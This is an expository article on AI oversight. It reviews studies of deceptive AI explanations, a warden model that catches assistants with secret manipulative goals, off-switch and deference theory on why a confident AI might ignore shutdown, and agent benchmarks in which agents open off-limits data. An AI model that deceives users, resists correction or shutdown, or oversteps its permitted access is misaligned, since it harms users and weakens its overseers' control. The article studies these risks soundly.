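So far the AI helpers have mostly been honest, but *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) tested deceptive ones. 589 people judged news headlines with help from an AI. Its deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than its honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than the same wrong verdicts did without an explanation.

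A critique is also a verdict with an explanation, so a dishonest critic could talk a reviewer out of approving sound work. Confidence may not protect the reviewer, since MIT Media Lab reports that people who were confident in their own knowledge were sometimes more influenced by the misleading explanations.

People found deceptive explanations less convincing when the reasoning was illogical. Questions like those in the 2023 experiment, which ask whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given, may therefore help people spot such explanations. But a deceptive explanation can be logical if it starts from a false claim. For example, an AI could argue that paragraph 3 is correct because it gives the maker's recommended dose for children. That reasoning is logical even if the maker recommends a different dose, so the pharmacist would have to check the dose on the packet.

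### A second AI that warns the user

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tried using a separate model, which they call a warden, to protect people from manipulation. The warden reads a person's conversation with an AI assistant and can send the person a private warning after each of the assistant's messages. It can't see the assistant's hidden reasoning or block its messages.

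In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI assistant: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board, and how much access to give a coding tool. In two of the four, the assistant had a secret goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. It achieved this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the assistant. The reduction was smallest for hiring, where it was 19 points and could be due to chance.

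The warden also raised false alarms about honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring decision, it often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. Some false alarms did little harm, because people who refused an honest coding tool access to a folder often offered it the specific files it needed.

Whether a warden improves decisions overall depends on how common manipulative assistants are. If a share p of assistants are manipulative and each lost decision matters equally, the warden does more good than harm when

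35.0 × p > 8.6 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 20%. In the experiment it was 50%. Most assistants in ordinary use are probably honest, so a warden with this error rate would spoil more good decisions than it saved. It could still be worthwhile where manipulation would be very costly, such as when a person is deciding whether to let an AI into a company's files.

### Whether an AI can choose the questions

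Some critics object that asking an AI which questions to ask is no different from asking it what to do. An overseer who doesn't know what matters can't tell whether the AI has left out the important question. If the overseer could trust the AI to choose the right questions, they could also trust its verdict, and there would be no oversight problem.

This is too strong as an argument against individual questions. If an AI's question leads the pharmacist to paragraph 3, and the packet shows that a child should have half that dose, she has found a real mistake. It doesn't matter whether the AI was trustworthy, because she checked the answer against something the AI did not control. Similarly, a programmer can run a program on an input an AI suggests and watch it crash. Whether the leaflet's tone is reassuring enough is harder to check this way.

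The objection is much stronger for missing questions. The pharmacist can confirm that paragraph 3 is wrong, but not that the AI has asked about every other error. Having several models suggest questions would help if they missed different errors, but models often miss the same ones. She can also write down her own questions before she reads the AI's. Fischer and colleagues cite a study in which similar measures, such as showing people the AI's explanation only after they had made a decision, reduced over-reliance on AI but did not eliminate it.

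Planting mistakes is a more direct test. The publisher could hide 20 mistakes across several leaflets and count how many of them reviewers find with the help of the AI's questions. By the same arithmetic as for the rail company's letters, even if reviewers found all 20, their miss rate could still be around 14%. If they found all of 100 planted mistakes, a miss rate above 3% would be unlikely.

These calculations assume the planted mistakes are like real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that bugs inserted by people differed from those that models make, and were usually harder to spot. The AI must also be unable to tell which mistakes are planted. Otherwise, a deceptive AI could ask about those and not mention the rest. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, but performance improved smoothly with size. Planted mistakes are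 therefore a good way to test a helper that might be careless or poorly trained, but a weaker safeguard against a highly capable helper that might be dishonest.

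## Training a model to ask what the user means

A reviewer has less to correct if the AI finds out what the person wants before it does the work. A single clarifying question would often be enough, but language models have tended to guess instead, perhaps partly because of how people rate the models' replies.

### Why ratings can discourage questions

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long a football match lasts. It can answer "90 minutes", which is right for soccer, or ask which kind of football the person means. In ordinary RLHF, raters compare the two replies without continuing the conversation. If 60% of them are thinking of soccer, those raters will probably prefer the answer, because it is complete and correct, while the question hasn't yet given them any information. Even if all the other raters prefer the question, the answer wins by 60 to 40. The reward model then learns to score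 the answer higher, and training favours it even though it is wrong for 40% of people.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest that models rarely ask what the user means because raters mark such questions down. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning of the word "football". They present the explanation as speculation and did not measure how often raters mark questions down.

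Tests of older models suggest another cause. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) tested two versions of GPT-3, one with no further training and one trained further on human-written examples. Neither had learned from preference ratings, yet both usually answered questions like "Where in England was she born?" without asking who "she" was. They could recognise such questions as ambiguous after seeing a few labelled examples, but instructing them to ask when a question was ambiguous had little effect. Kuhn and colleagues suspected that the models' training text contained few conversations with clarifying questions. If so, ratings may reinforce a habit that models already have.

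### Rating a question by the answer it leads to

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose letting the conversation continue before anyone rates the reply. Human raters could do this, but the team used simulated users.

1. The researchers take a question that people have understood in several ways, with the correct answer for each. Each answer stands for one simulated user.
2. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
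3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question in line with the answer it wants.
4. The model reads the reply and gives a final answer.
5. The researchers rank the clarifying questions and the direct answer by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. A direct answer wins any tie, which discourages needless questions.
6. They train the model to prefer the higher-ranked replies.

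In the football example, the direct answer would satisfy 60% of users and a good clarifying question would satisfy all of them.

The team trained three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, on questions that people had typed into Google. The test contained 788 questions with one answer and 1,172 ambiguous questions with an average of 3.7 answers each. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a model gives more of the expected answers and fewer wrong ones.

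| Model | Always answers directly | Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | Always asks, trained on later turns | Chooses whether to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 |

Rating responses by the later turns of the conversation beat the ordinary reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Both versions always asked a clarifying question, so the difference came from asking better ones.

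The scores probably overstate how much clarifying questions would help real people. Asking them also improved answers to questions that had only one meaning, from 31.2 to 42.9 for Llama 3. The test used GPT-4 as a simulated user and gave it the correct answer. The team threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still include a clue. A real person who asks when a treaty ended doesn't know the date, so they can't give the model a clue to it.

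The models were much worse at deciding when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so for about 56% of the questions. It scored 24.3, compared with the 23.4 it would have scored by asking equally often but at random. Its choices matched people's judgement of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. A separate model trained only to make this decision matched people's judgement 59.0% of the time, but led to slightly worse answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that asking about an ambiguous question is useless if the model can't use the reply.

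### CLEAT

In *CLEAT* (October 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues train agents to judge whether a question will improve the result. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking for the latest acceptable arrival time could decide the choice, whereas asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller without helping the agent choose.

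A more informative answer can be much less useful. Suppose an agent has to predict a coin toss, and can learn either the result or an unrelated random number from 1 to 1,000. The number carries about ten times as much information, measured in bits, but leaves the agent with a 50% chance of being right. Methods that reward a model for asking informative questions can therefore reward questions that don't help it do the task.

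CLEAT measures the value of a question by running the same conversation both ways.

1. Training starts from some point in a conversation with a simulated user, whose full wishes the agent can't see.
2. In some runs, the system asks a particular question at that point. In others, the agent carries on as it normally would, which may include asking questions of its own.
3. The value of the question is the difference between the average results of the two sets of runs.
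4. The researchers use these results to train the agent, and also a small second model, called a controller, that predicts the value of each possible question.
5. They repeat the process with the improved agent.

After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value, and the system asks it only if that value is above zero.

The researchers tested a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, in ten settings, and CLEAT had the highest average score in all of them. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. The trained agent kept most of this improvement without the controller, scoring 59.5%.

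One of the tests, IN3, mixes instructions that leave out important details with complete ones. CLEAT asked before answering on 85.6% of the incomplete instructions. Over the whole test, it chose correctly between asking and proceeding 83.95% of the time, compared with 65.74% for the same model before training. The paper does not report how often CLEAT asked needless questions, but these figures imply a minimum. Since the overall figure averages the results on both kinds of instruction and is lower than 85.6%, CLEAT must have been right on fewer than 83.95% of the complete instructions. It therefore asked a needless question on more than 16% of them.

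Asking also didn't guarantee that the agent found out everything it needed. On the incomplete instructions, CLEAT recovered about 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance. In another test, researchers removed necessary information from problems, and CLEAT settled every missing point in only 35% of tasks. But when they deleted the second number from a problem about finding one number's inverse modulo another, CLEAT asked for it and got the right answer, while two agents trained by other methods made one up.

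Larger models were not much better at deciding when to ask. Without special training, Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters correctly decided whether to ask on 65.7%, 67.0% and 70.1% of IN3 instructions. This suggests that developers can't rely on greater ability alone to produce good questions, though even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

All the users in these tests were simulated by language models, which can keep answering questions long after a person would lose patience. Where a benchmark doesn't penalize questions, CLEAT gives no weight to the user's time, and the only limit is the number of turns in the conversation. With real users, asking whenever the predicted benefit is above zero could produce many questions that aren't worth answering. The method also has to replay the same moment with the same user goal several times, which developers can't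 easily do with live users.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a man tells an AI assistant to cancel his Thursday appointment, and his calendar shows two. The assistant guesses which one he means and is right with probability p. Cancelling the right appointment is worth G to him, and cancelling the wrong one costs him L. On average, guessing is worth

p × G − (1 − p) × L

A question costs him c in time and annoyance. His reply is wrong with probability e, perhaps because he taps the wrong option, and the assistant does whatever he replies. On average, asking is worth

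(1 − e) × G − e × L − c

Asking is therefore better than guessing when

(G + L) × ((1 − p) − e) > c

The second bracket is how much the question reduces the chance of a mistake. Each mistake it prevents is worth G + L, because the man gets what he wanted and avoids the loss.

Suppose G is 10, c is 1, the assistant guesses correctly 95% of the time, and the man's replies are always right. If a mistake would make him lose a hospital scan with a long waiting list, L might be 100. The left side is then 110 × 0.05 = 5.5, which is more than 1, so the assistant should ask. If he would only lose a haircut that he can easily rebook, L might be 2. The left side is then 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, so the assistant should guess. It should ask about the scan if its chance of guessing wrong is above 0.9%, and about the haircut if it is above 8.3%.

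Now suppose that the man is distracted and 6% of his replies are wrong. Even with the scan at stake, the left side becomes

110 × (0.05 − 0.06) = −1.1

so asking would do harm even if it cost nothing. An assistant that obeys every reply would make more mistakes than one that guesses.

A better assistant would weigh the reply against what it already believed. If the man picks the appointment that it thought unlikely, the chance that he means it is

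(0.05 × 0.94) / (0.05 × 0.94 + 0.95 × 0.06) ≈ 45%

The assistant should ask him to confirm, because a hospital scan is at stake and the odds are close to even. If he picks the appointment it expected, it can go ahead with more confidence. The simple formula therefore undervalues questions for an assistant that can use the replies well. Huang and colleagues make the related point that a question's value depends on the agent that receives the answer. In one of their examples, a user asked for "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied this into a badly formed search, while the trained one found flights on a single airline.

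### Questions of fact and questions about wishes

As models improve, p rises, and some questions stop being worth asking. Suppose the assistant needs to know when the hospital closes. If it looks up the hours and is wrong 1% of the time, while the man answers from memory and is wrong 10% of the time, asking him makes a mistake more likely, however high the stakes are.

Greater ability helps an assistant much less with knowing which appointment a user wants to cancel than with questions of fact. The assistant can only infer this from what the user has said and done, while the user rarely gets it wrong. Asking people what they want should therefore keep much of its value even when the assistant no longer benefits from asking them about facts.

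CLEAT's training gives some support to the first half of this argument. A question becomes more valuable as the agent gets better at using the answer, and less valuable as it gets better at working without one. When the researchers stopped updating the controller during training, so that it kept predicting the value of questions for the untrained agent, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points. In one example, a user asked for a program that calculates an average from a table, without saying which column to use. The untrained model chose the first column. After training, the model wrote a program that let the user pick a column by name, so the question was no longer necessary. The paper doesn't compare questions of fact with questions about wishes.

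The distinction isn't absolute. An assistant that remembers years of conversations can predict many ordinary wishes, such as an aisle seat, and needn't ask about them. People also don't always know what they want until they see the result, so their answers can be wrong too. But mistakes may do more harm as people trust AI with larger tasks. If an assistant guesses correctly 99% of the time and the harm from a mistake is 1,000, the left side of the formula is 1,010 × 0.01 = 10.1. This assistant has more reason to ask than the less accurate one had about the scan.

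### Assistance games

The appointment example covers one decision. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) developed a general theory of machines that are unsure what people want. It describes what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and a robot both act and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what they want, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possibility and learns from what the person does.

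A robot in this position has a reason to ask questions even if no rule requires it to, because better information leads to a higher reward for both players. The person also has a reason to teach. In one example from the paper, a robot watches a person make some office supplies and then makes many more. The person can make two paper clips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

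Suppose a staple is worth 51p to the person and a paper clip 49p. If she thinks only about her own output, she will make two staples, worth £1.02. The robot will conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90, worth £45.90. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 2p less, but the robot can learn that she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth £50. The same action can mean different things depending on whether the person is just working or trying to show the robot what she wants. If the robot could ask her what she prefers, she wouldn't have to make anything to show it.

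In CLEAT, too, the user has a goal that the agent can't see, and the agent succeeds by meeting it. But CLEAT learns from the results of simulated conversations, whereas the robot in the theory calculates with an explicit probability for each thing the person might want.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, also from 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the theory to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. If U is the unknown value of the plan to the person, and the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth the average of U or zero, whichever is larger in each case. This is never less than the robot could get by deciding for itself:

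E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the assistant tells the man which appointment it is about to cancel, and he can stop it. With p at 95% and L at 100, acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. Waiting for his response is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, because he stops every mistake. As long as the assistant might be wrong, it benefits from letting him overrule it.

### Whether a confident machine stops deferring

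If p reaches 100%, waiting and acting are both worth 10, so the assistant no longer gains anything by waiting. It may even do better by ignoring the man if he sometimes makes mistakes. If he makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting gains

(1 − p) × (1 − e) × L − p × e × G

The first part is the benefit when he stops a mistake, and the second is the loss when he stops a correct action. With e at 6%, the gain turns negative once the assistant is more than about 99.4% sure. An assistant that only tries to maximise the man's reward would then cancel the appointment even if he told it to stop.

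Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of this approach to AI safety, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it can from people, it has no reason to let them correct it. A very capable machine might also learn more about people by studying them than by obeying them. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that if programmers make a mistake in the set of goals the machine considers possible, it can become confident in a wrong goal and lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. More evidence won't necessarily help, because the machine may have ruled out the correct explanation from the start.

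One reply is that a machine that knows what people want should sometimes overrule them. A self-driving car shouldn't stop on a motorway because a toddler in the back seat tells it to. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, proved that when people are imperfect, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows every order. But they also found that it performs worse if its model of people is wrong. They looked for ways a robot could detect this, and concluded that it should err on the side of obedience.

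Another reply is to keep the machine uncertain by having it consider a wide range of goals and allow for people changing their minds. This would delay the problem and make a confident mistake less likely. But designers would find it hard to guarantee, because they would have to include the right goal in the range without knowing what it is.

Carey suggests making obedience to shutdown commands depend on less, for example on one small part of the system that people have verified, instead of on the machine's entire model of human goals. A machine that follows such a rule will obey some mistaken commands. With the numbers above, an assistant that is 99.9% accurate loses about 0.5 per decision by always letting the man stop it. But if it estimates its accuracy at 99.9% when the true figure is 95%, the same rule gains him about 4.1 per decision. The rule is therefore worth having if the chance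 of such overconfidence is more than about one in nine. The loss seems acceptable where mistakes are serious, although the theory of assistance games doesn't provide a way to build a capable machine that reliably follows the rule.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both documents give general advice on when to ask users what they mean. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

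OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. This should raise p in the formula and make some questions unnecessary.

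Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the spec's new advice on when to ask users. The model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can. It should check with users when it expects they might regret the request on reflection, or when there is a new opportunity they might want. Otherwise it should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. Under the spec, the model also must not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". For example, it can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

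This limits what a confident model may do, at least on paper. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new version of the Model Spec also has a section on human oversight, under which models should make their mistakes visible and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. OpenAI therefore doesn't rely on the model's uncertainty to make it accept correction.

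Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to look for the most plausible meaning of a request, without taking it too literally or assuming too much about what the person "really" wants. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, it should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question without stopping or making easily reversible choices. It should be especially careful before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This is close to what the formula implies, since L is small for a reversible choice and large for a destructive one.

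Neither company gives a number for how sure a model should be before it acts, or for how much a user's time is worth. Developers have to train models to make these judgements. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

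## What coding agents ask about and what they leave unasked

Much of the evidence on how AI systems question people during real work comes from coding agents, which carry out long tasks and leave a record. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they had Claude classify them. They compared simple and complex tasks across 500,000 sessions. They also sampled 500,000 occasions when Claude Code stopped on its own and 500,000 when a user interrupted it, and grouped the reasons. The most common reasons are listed below.

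| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
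| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on tasks of minimal complexity. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it "may not be stopping at the right moments" and may ask unnecessary questions. A complex task involves more decisions, so an agent could ask twice as often without judging any better which decisions to ask about.

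The interruptions suggest that Claude Code missed some useful questions, since users who stepped in to supply missing context might have supplied it earlier if asked. But the study can't show how often this happened. It also covers only one product, used mostly for software, between late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. To find out what agents fail to ask, researchers need tasks with known missing information.

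### Removing one kind of information at a time

Researchers call a task underspecified if the request leaves out or blurs the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent may do. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested how agents handle each of these gaps. They started from 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio, scheduling meetings and setting permissions on a folder. For each task they wrote one complete request and six incomplete ones, in which one kind of information was either ambiguous or missing:

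- The goal is the result the user wants, such as the number of lines in a file.
- The context is what the agent needs to know to produce that result, such as which sales records to use.
- The limits are rules about what the agent may do, such as which files it must not open.

Each of the 20 agents paired one of five models with one of four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with its instructions and tools. Each agent attempted every request three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs.

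The researchers counted a run as a success only if it completed the intended task and stayed within the intended limits, including any that the request didn't mention.

| Request | Completed the task | Stayed within the limits | Success | Asked a question | Estimated gain from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
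| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

When the goal was missing, success fell from 76.5% to 12.5%, but agents asked a question in almost a third of runs. Before changing anything in the folder task, one agent listed its tools, read the policy and then asked which permissions to set.

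When the request left out the limits, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with the complete request. They stayed within the limits in only 4.7% of runs, and did not complete the task in any of those. They asked a question in 4.9% of runs.

Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues took each run that contained a question and replaced its result with the same agent's average result on the complete request. The gain in success is therefore the share of runs that asked, multiplied by the average improvement in those runs:

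- Goal missing: 0.318 × 0.755 ≈ 24 points
- Limits missing: 0.049 × 0.648 ≈ 3 points

The average improvement from asking is similar in the two cases. Most of the gap comes from agents rarely asking when the limits were missing. If they had asked about missing limits as often as about missing goals, with the same improvement each time, the gain would have been about 21 points instead of 3.

### Why a missing limit prompts no question

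One task was to find three possible times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The complete request included an instruction not to open protected profiles, and one tool's description had a warning that the tool would expose private account information. The version with missing limits left out both.

If the request hadn't mentioned a meeting, the agent would have had to ask or guess what to schedule. Without the warnings, it can still open the profile, find the times and write the invitation, and nothing in the work shows that information is missing. The agent sees no chance of a mistake, so under the formula for when a question is worth asking, it has no reason to ask, however harmful a mistake would be.

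The finished work may not reveal the problem either. In another task, agents using one of the DeepSeek models wrote 12 reports on a website's access logs. Some requests fully stated what was off limits, and others stated it ambiguously. In five of the 12 runs, the agent opened material that the full version of the request put off limits. Only the logs of the agents' actions showed this. All 12 reports were identical, so someone who checked only the reports would have approved every one.

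An overseer who relies on an agent to raise problems will hear mostly about those that stop the work. If the agent asks nothing, the request may have been clear, or it may have left out a limit that the agent had no reason to suspect. Huang and colleagues advise users to state which actions and data they permit before describing the result they want. Users can also forget to state a limit, which is one reason to have permission prompts that appear whether or not the agent sees a problem.

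### What the AM-Bench figures can support

An agent that breaks a rule it was never told about isn't disobeying. The meeting request that left out the limits even told the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and a careful human assistant would probably have opened the profile too. The 4.7% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether agents respect rules they know about. When the requests were complete, agents stayed within the limits 98.7% of the time.

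The results for ambiguous limits are more worrying. In that version of the meeting task, the request still banned clearly secret material, but the tool's description presented the profile as relevant to the final submission. The agent therefore had reason to wonder whether the profile was off limits. Across all tasks with ambiguous limits, agents broke the intended limits in more than half of runs and asked a question in only 5.8%.

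The success rate for missing goals understates how well the agents did, because an agent that correctly stopped to ask got no reply and usually failed the task. In a closer look at one agent, about half of the runs that stayed within the limits but didn't finish contained a question.

The estimated gains generously assume that the reply to any question would supply all the missing information, so an agent that asked only about a file name would also learn which files were private. They also leave out any limits the agent broke before it asked. Even the 3-point gain estimated for missing limits may therefore be too high, at least at the rate these agents asked questions.

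How often an agent asked depended heavily on its harness. Across the six incomplete requests, agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. One DeepSeek model asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with another harness, OpenClaw. One of the GPT-5.6 models asked less often with NullClaw (10.5%) than with OpenClaw (19.4%). A developer can't tell how readily an agent will ask by testing the model in a different harness. The Codex harness ran with its approval requests switched off, so some actions in these tests might have needed a person's permission in ordinary use.

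### Research reports that answer a different question

An agent can also carry on when a request lacks information other than limits. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They first studied how three junior researchers reworded their questions after an unsatisfactory report. The original questions often left out the scope (such as a period or a group of patients), the correct technical term, or the kind of answer wanted. They then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests.

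The agents asked for clarification in 0% to 18% of runs, depending on the agent, the test and which information was missing. In most runs they showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. On one test, removing all three kinds of information lowered each agent's average report score by 60% to 65%.

One question was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the agent's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Agents' sources generally supported their claims about as well as before, so checking the citations would not have revealed that a report answered the wrong question.

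When agents noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of the four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed no gap. Agents may notice only the most serious gaps, so this doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. Readers can also see from a stated assumption what to correct, but the scores didn't count this benefit.

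The agents weren't told that a question might be incomplete, and the public version of one agent couldn't continue a conversation. An agent designed to produce a report from a single message is unlikely to reply with a question, so developers would need to change the product as well as the model to get it to ask.

### Which questions help

More questions don't always lead to better work. In *Asking What Matters* (April 2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig took real bug reports and had GPT-5 rewrite them with some information removed. Different models then asked questions about the shortened reports, and a simulated user answered from the full versions. The same coding agent tried to fix the bugs each time, so any difference in success came from the questions. One of the models asking questions was a small one the researchers had trained for the job.

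| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model's lead over GPT-5 is three bugs out of 250, which could easily be chance. It did about as well while asking 41% fewer questions, which is the more useful result.

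Its training rewarded questions that were specific to the bug report, asked for something the report didn't already contain, could be answered by the user, and sought the kind of information that helps an agent fix bugs. Descriptions of what had gone wrong, such as error messages, seemed to help most, although the differences between kinds of information were uncertain.

One bug put unwanted spaces into PDFs. The trained model asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit characters or came from the typesetting program's own spacing, which most people reporting the bug wouldn't know.

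As the number of questions rose, the share that the user could answer fell and success levelled off. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions from training, the agent fixed only 24.4% of bugs, barely more than it fixed without asking questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's instructions with useless material.

This is plausible, but the reported figures don't establish it. The version without that reward still did slightly better than asking no questions. GPT-5 nano had almost the same share of answerable questions, about 34%, and reached 29.6%. The share was only 37% even for the fully trained model, so answerability can't explain all the differences. A real user might also know things that the full report doesn't mention.

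Another problem is that the training rewards questions for helping to fix bugs. None of the researchers' six kinds of information covers which files or systems the agent may touch. CLEAT has a similar weakness because it values a question by how much it improves the agent's result. Such methods would teach an agent to ask about private files only if opening them without permission lowered its score. Otherwise, training could make agents better at asking about obstacles without teaching them to ask what they are allowed to do.

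### Asking several things at once

The burden on the user also depends on how an agent groups its questions. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eleven coding agents 2,250 ambiguous programming tasks and told them to ask for clarification. The agents averaged between 1.49 and 2.40 exchanges to clarify a missing detail. The fastest, GPT5-Coder, tended to put several questions in one message. The slowest, Qwen2.5-Coder, might ask what type of data to expect, wait for the reply, and only later ask about the sort order.

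These averages cover only the details that the agent eventually clarified, so an agent that gives up early can look efficient. The coding tool Aider, using GPT-5, took 1.58 exchanges on average but recovered only 40% of the missing details, compared with 95% for GPT5-Coder. A single message with many questions also takes longer to read and answer than one with few.

Agents had the most trouble with vague words such as "clean up", which can look like complete instructions. Similarly, AM-Bench found that agents asked about ambiguous goals and context less often than about missing ones. An agent may therefore be less likely to ask for clarification when someone writes "tidy the old files" than when someone forgets to say what to do with the old files.

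### Stopping before the important questions

Building new software usually takes more questions than fixing a bug, which may need only a few good ones. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance website Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and questioned a simulated client for as long as it chose, then built the software without further contact. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed all the tests on 67% of tasks.

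The researchers also tried two of the weaker models with no questions, and with all the requirements from the start.

| Model | No questions | With questions | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Questions made a very large difference, but all nine models stopped asking too soon. When they chose to start building, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the initial request, depending on the model. This client knew all the requirements, so an agent could still have learned a lot by asking more. The person reporting a bug often had nothing more to tell, so these results don't conflict with those for bug reports.

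The set-up may be part of why the agents stopped early. The client answered only what an agent asked, and the agents' instructions discouraged long general questionnaires. The instructions also told the agents to clarify important details, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have asked without being told to. Another model checked the client's replies before the agents saw them and corrected mistakes in about 6%, a check that real clients don't usually have.

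Letting the agents ask questions while coding made the results worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with what the client told them later. Stronger models might cope better, but the result is a reason to settle important points before work starts. An agent that discovers a problem halfway through still has to ask about it, and also has to find and change whatever it built on the wrong assumption.

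### Asking an agent what it has understood

An overseer can also question the agent before it starts work. In SWE-Clar, a separate copy of each agent, with the same record of the client's answers, answered 512 questions about what the software should do, and another model marked the answers. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its software passed the tests for that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when the explanation was wrong. A wrong explanation is therefore a useful warning if the overseer knows the requirements well enough to recognise it.

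The warning was least useful for the most capable model. GPT-6 Astra gave only 19 wrong explanations, and it had correctly explained about 68% of the requirements its software failed. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the weakest model, the figure was about a third. As agents get better at understanding requests, more of their remaining mistakes may come from carrying them out.

In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error for malformed data but accept an empty list. However, its program converted the input into a list before checking it, which turned one kind of malformed data into an empty list that the program accepted. The overseer could have found the mistake by running the program on that input, but not by asking the agent what the program was supposed to do.

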